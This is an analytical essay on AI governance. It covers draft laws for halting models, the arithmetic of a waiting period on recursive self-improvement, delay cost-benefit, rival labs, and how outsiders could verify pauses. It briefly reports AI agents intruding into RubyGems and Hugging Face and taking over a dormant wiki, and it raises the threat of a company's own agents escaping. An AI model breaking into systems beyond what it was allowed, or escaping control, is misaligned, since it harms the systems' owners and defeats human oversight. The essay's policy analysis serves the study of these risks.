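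Two other proposals were much less strict. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states could add to. OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. According to Diario TI, it relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role.

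### How much would a waiting period slow self-improvement?

Suppose each generation of models takes 60 days to build, and nobody can start on the next until the latest model is available to help. A wait of w days makes the cycle 60 + w days long, so the rate of progress falls by

1 − 60/(60 + w)

With Anthropic's 14 days, the cycle takes 74 days and progress slows by 19%. With 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, the cycle takes 135 days and progress slows by 56%.

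In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model during the wait, so they would lose only the extra help from the new one. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old, then in w days of waiting they still do w/s days' worth of work at the new speed. The cycle then takes 60 + w(1 − 1/s) days, as long as the new model becomes available before the work is finished.

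| How much faster research goes with the new model | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| The old model is useless and work stops | 19% | 56% |
| 2 times | 10% | 38% |
| 1.2 times | 4% | 17% |

In the bottom right case, the team uses older models to finish the next generation after about 72 days, before the wait is over. A longer wait would make almost no difference unless it also covered older models.

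A fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress, which is useful. If AI shortened a generation to 10 days and older models were no real substitute, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by 58%. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan repost hostile to his plan. The comparison is apt, though 14 days would hardly affect progress at today's speed.

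The wait also gives people time to study the new model. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, slightly more than 75 days. In 14 days, evaluators could run prepared tests and look for obvious misbehaviour, but they couldn't repeat a study like METR's. A 75-day wait is therefore much easier to defend as time for inspection than a 14-day wait. Anthropic calls its own wait experimental and may lengthen it.

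### When is a delay worth the cost?

A delay pays if the harm it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

cost of delay < fall in the probability of harm × size of the harm

If a delay costs $5 billion and the harm would cost $1 trillion, the delay is worth it if it reduces the probability of the harm by more than 0.5 percentage points. A threat model in which the harm has a 0.3% probability can't justify this delay, since even a perfect precaution would remove only 0.3 points. If the probability is 2%, the delay has to remove more than a quarter of the risk.

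The answer also depends on who does the calculation. A company that expected to pay for only a tenth of the harm would compare its $5 billion with $100 billion, so it would delay only if that cut the risk by more than 5 points. It would refuse a delay that cut the risk by between 0.5 and 5 points, even though society would gain from it. This is the strongest economic argument for a legal requirement, and it holds even if everyone at the company is honest.

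In practice, estimates of the probability are rarely good enough to settle whether a delay is justified. SaferAI's range for losses from one kind of ransomware attack spanned a factor of about 200. If a delay might reduce the risk by anything from 0.05 to 10 points, we can't use the formula to decide whether to pay $5 billion for it. The formula can still support a cheaper step, such as a week of extra testing for $100 million. The testing would be worth its cost if it reduced the risk by 0.01 points, and the results would help us decide about the larger delay.

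The reduction in risk also has to come from work done during the delay. Amodei writes that he rejected the idea of a pause in 2023 because the models of that period were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. By that test, a company can more easily justify six weeks spent protecting weights than six weeks of general caution, because it can name the attack the work will prevent.

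### If rivals carry on

If a company stops development, a less careful one may simply take its place. Anthropic once promised to accept that risk. Sarah Myers West, whose comments appear in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, summarises the old policy as a promise to stop building models if their capabilities exceeded the company's ability to keep them safe. The February 2026 version dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

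Four months later, according to Fudan University's summary, Anthropic argued for a coordinated slowdown and warned that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less. The laboratory that paused would fall behind while the others continued. In November, Anthropic delayed its training run even though its rivals had not promised to do the same. Freedom Bunker points out that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have argued for continued rapid development, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*.

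How much this matters depends on the threat. If Anthropic fears that someone will steal its weights, better security helps whatever Google does, at least until rivals have less protected models that are worth stealing. The same is true if it fears that its own agents will escape. Suppose five companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe in this way. The total risk is about 4.9% per year. If one company halves its risk, the total falls to about 4.4%, a reduction of nearly 0.5 points, which is close to the break-even value for the $5 billion delay.

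The objection is much stronger for recursive self-improvement. If Anthropic waits 14 days, another company can still run the same loop without waiting, and could take the lead. A law could require every company in the United States to wait, which would remove most of the competitive disadvantage among them.

A law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A waiting period would apply to every generation of models, so the delays would add up. If research goes twice as fast with each new model, a 75-day wait adds about 37 days per generation, which would use up a six-month lead in about five generations if Chinese developers kept their pace. If research goes 1.2 times as fast with each new model, the wait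 adds 12 days per generation, and the lead would last for 15 generations.

Amodei wants to protect the US lead with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres, while the United States pursues coordination with China on safety. Mowshowitz, in a review on his blog thezvi, thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Their arguments support waiting a few months over a few model generations, but not an indefinite slowdown by one country, which Amodei doesn't ask for. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

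### Can outsiders verify a pause?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will necessarily see when the run begins, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would have carried legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay happened, but it doesn't show how much the delay improved safety.

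The 14-day wait is even harder to check. Safety and alignment work is exempt, and Anthropic decides where such work ends and capabilities research begins. A project that helps a model follow instructions could count as either. Tech Trenches found no promise that anyone would check which jobs used the new model or publish a record of those jobs.

Embedded evaluators could provide that check by comparing the computing logs with the date training ended and reading a sample of the exempt projects. Amodei considers such evaluators the key to verifying any commitment about pace, and Anthropic has begun working with them. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implies, because they have trade secrets to protect. Anthropic also withheld much of METR's best evidence from the public.

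OpenAI's record shows why voluntary disclosure isn't enough. The Standard reports that the company acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders had made them public. Reuters found that OpenAI's staff chose not to disclose another case they knew about, in which agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI replied that the activity wasn't a security incident. It has since begun publishing regular reports of misbehaviour.

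To enforce a waiting period, a regulator needs the date training ended and reliable records of which model each research job used. It would need far more information to measure a company's rate of progress. This makes a waiting period one of the more verifiable limits on self-improvement, provided that the evaluators report to someone other than the company.

### Who writes the threat model?

Developers usually choose the threats, the tests and the threshold themselves. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei admitting that in Anthropic's risk reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". A company that wants to go ahead can leave out an awkward scenario. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI couldn't easily game. He adds that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California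 law and kept another as its real policy.

Companies can also gain by exaggerating a threat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of racing ahead with a technology and asking the government to save people from it. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, called Anthropic's June proposal for a slowdown "cost-free" rhetoric ahead of a share sale. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* reports both remarks. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the November essay, according to WPXI. A major index was adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so we can't infer from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

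Regulation may also protect established companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that regulating frontier laboratories lets incumbents write the rules and shut out newcomers. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this objection. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay for testing, evaluators and a waiting period with much less money than Anthropic, which raised about $81 billion when it listed. Public funding for the tests would help, as would fees that rise with revenue.

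The suspicion is reasonable, but a threat can be real even if someone profits from warning about it. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. The better response is to have someone other than the developer set the threat model. An agency could prescribe a minimum set of scenarios and let outside experts add others. Independent auditors could then check the company's answers, as Mowshowitz also wants. Le Pogam also worries that the plan depends on a regulator whom nobody controls. Publishing the reasons for each decision and allowing appeals to the courts would reduce that danger but make the regulator slower.

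The gap between Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's essay deserves more attention than the share price. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, contends that the company is lobbying for minimal oversight, regardless of the views in its essays. An Anthropic policy lead promised to revise the draft's language on state laws. The next version of the bill will be better evidence of what the company wants than the essay or critics' guesses about its motives.

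### False alarms cost real benefits

Unnecessary delays postpone AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, some people will die because a delay postponed the cure for their disease. Delays can also reduce safety, because defenders need capable models to find flaws before attackers do. OpenAI acknowledges that its August controls caused significant costs and delays to frontier research.

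False alarms make delays harder to justify. Suppose four out of five alarms are false and each alarm leads to a $5 billion delay. Society then spends $25 billion for every real danger. The delays break even only if the one that addresses the real danger cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm by 2.5 percentage points, instead of the 0.5 points needed if there were no false alarms. That may still be worthwhile for a model that can attack well-defended systems without human help, but it would not be for a model with slightly better scores on biology questions.

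Supporters of precaution reply that a delayed benefit usually still arrives, while a released pathogen or stolen model weights can't be taken back. This is a good argument for short delays, but it weakens as delays lengthen, because a year without a treatment does equally permanent harm to the people who needed it.

False alarms do less harm when precautions are narrow. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards blocked certain answers, but customers could still use the model for everything else. Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety research, and OpenAI moved safety work to its secured systems first. If OpenAI's staff mistakenly pause a run after an unexplained alert, they may lose a few hours of computing. A mistaken order under Amodei's law could stop a company's whole training programme for months, so the regulator should need much better evidence before issuing one.
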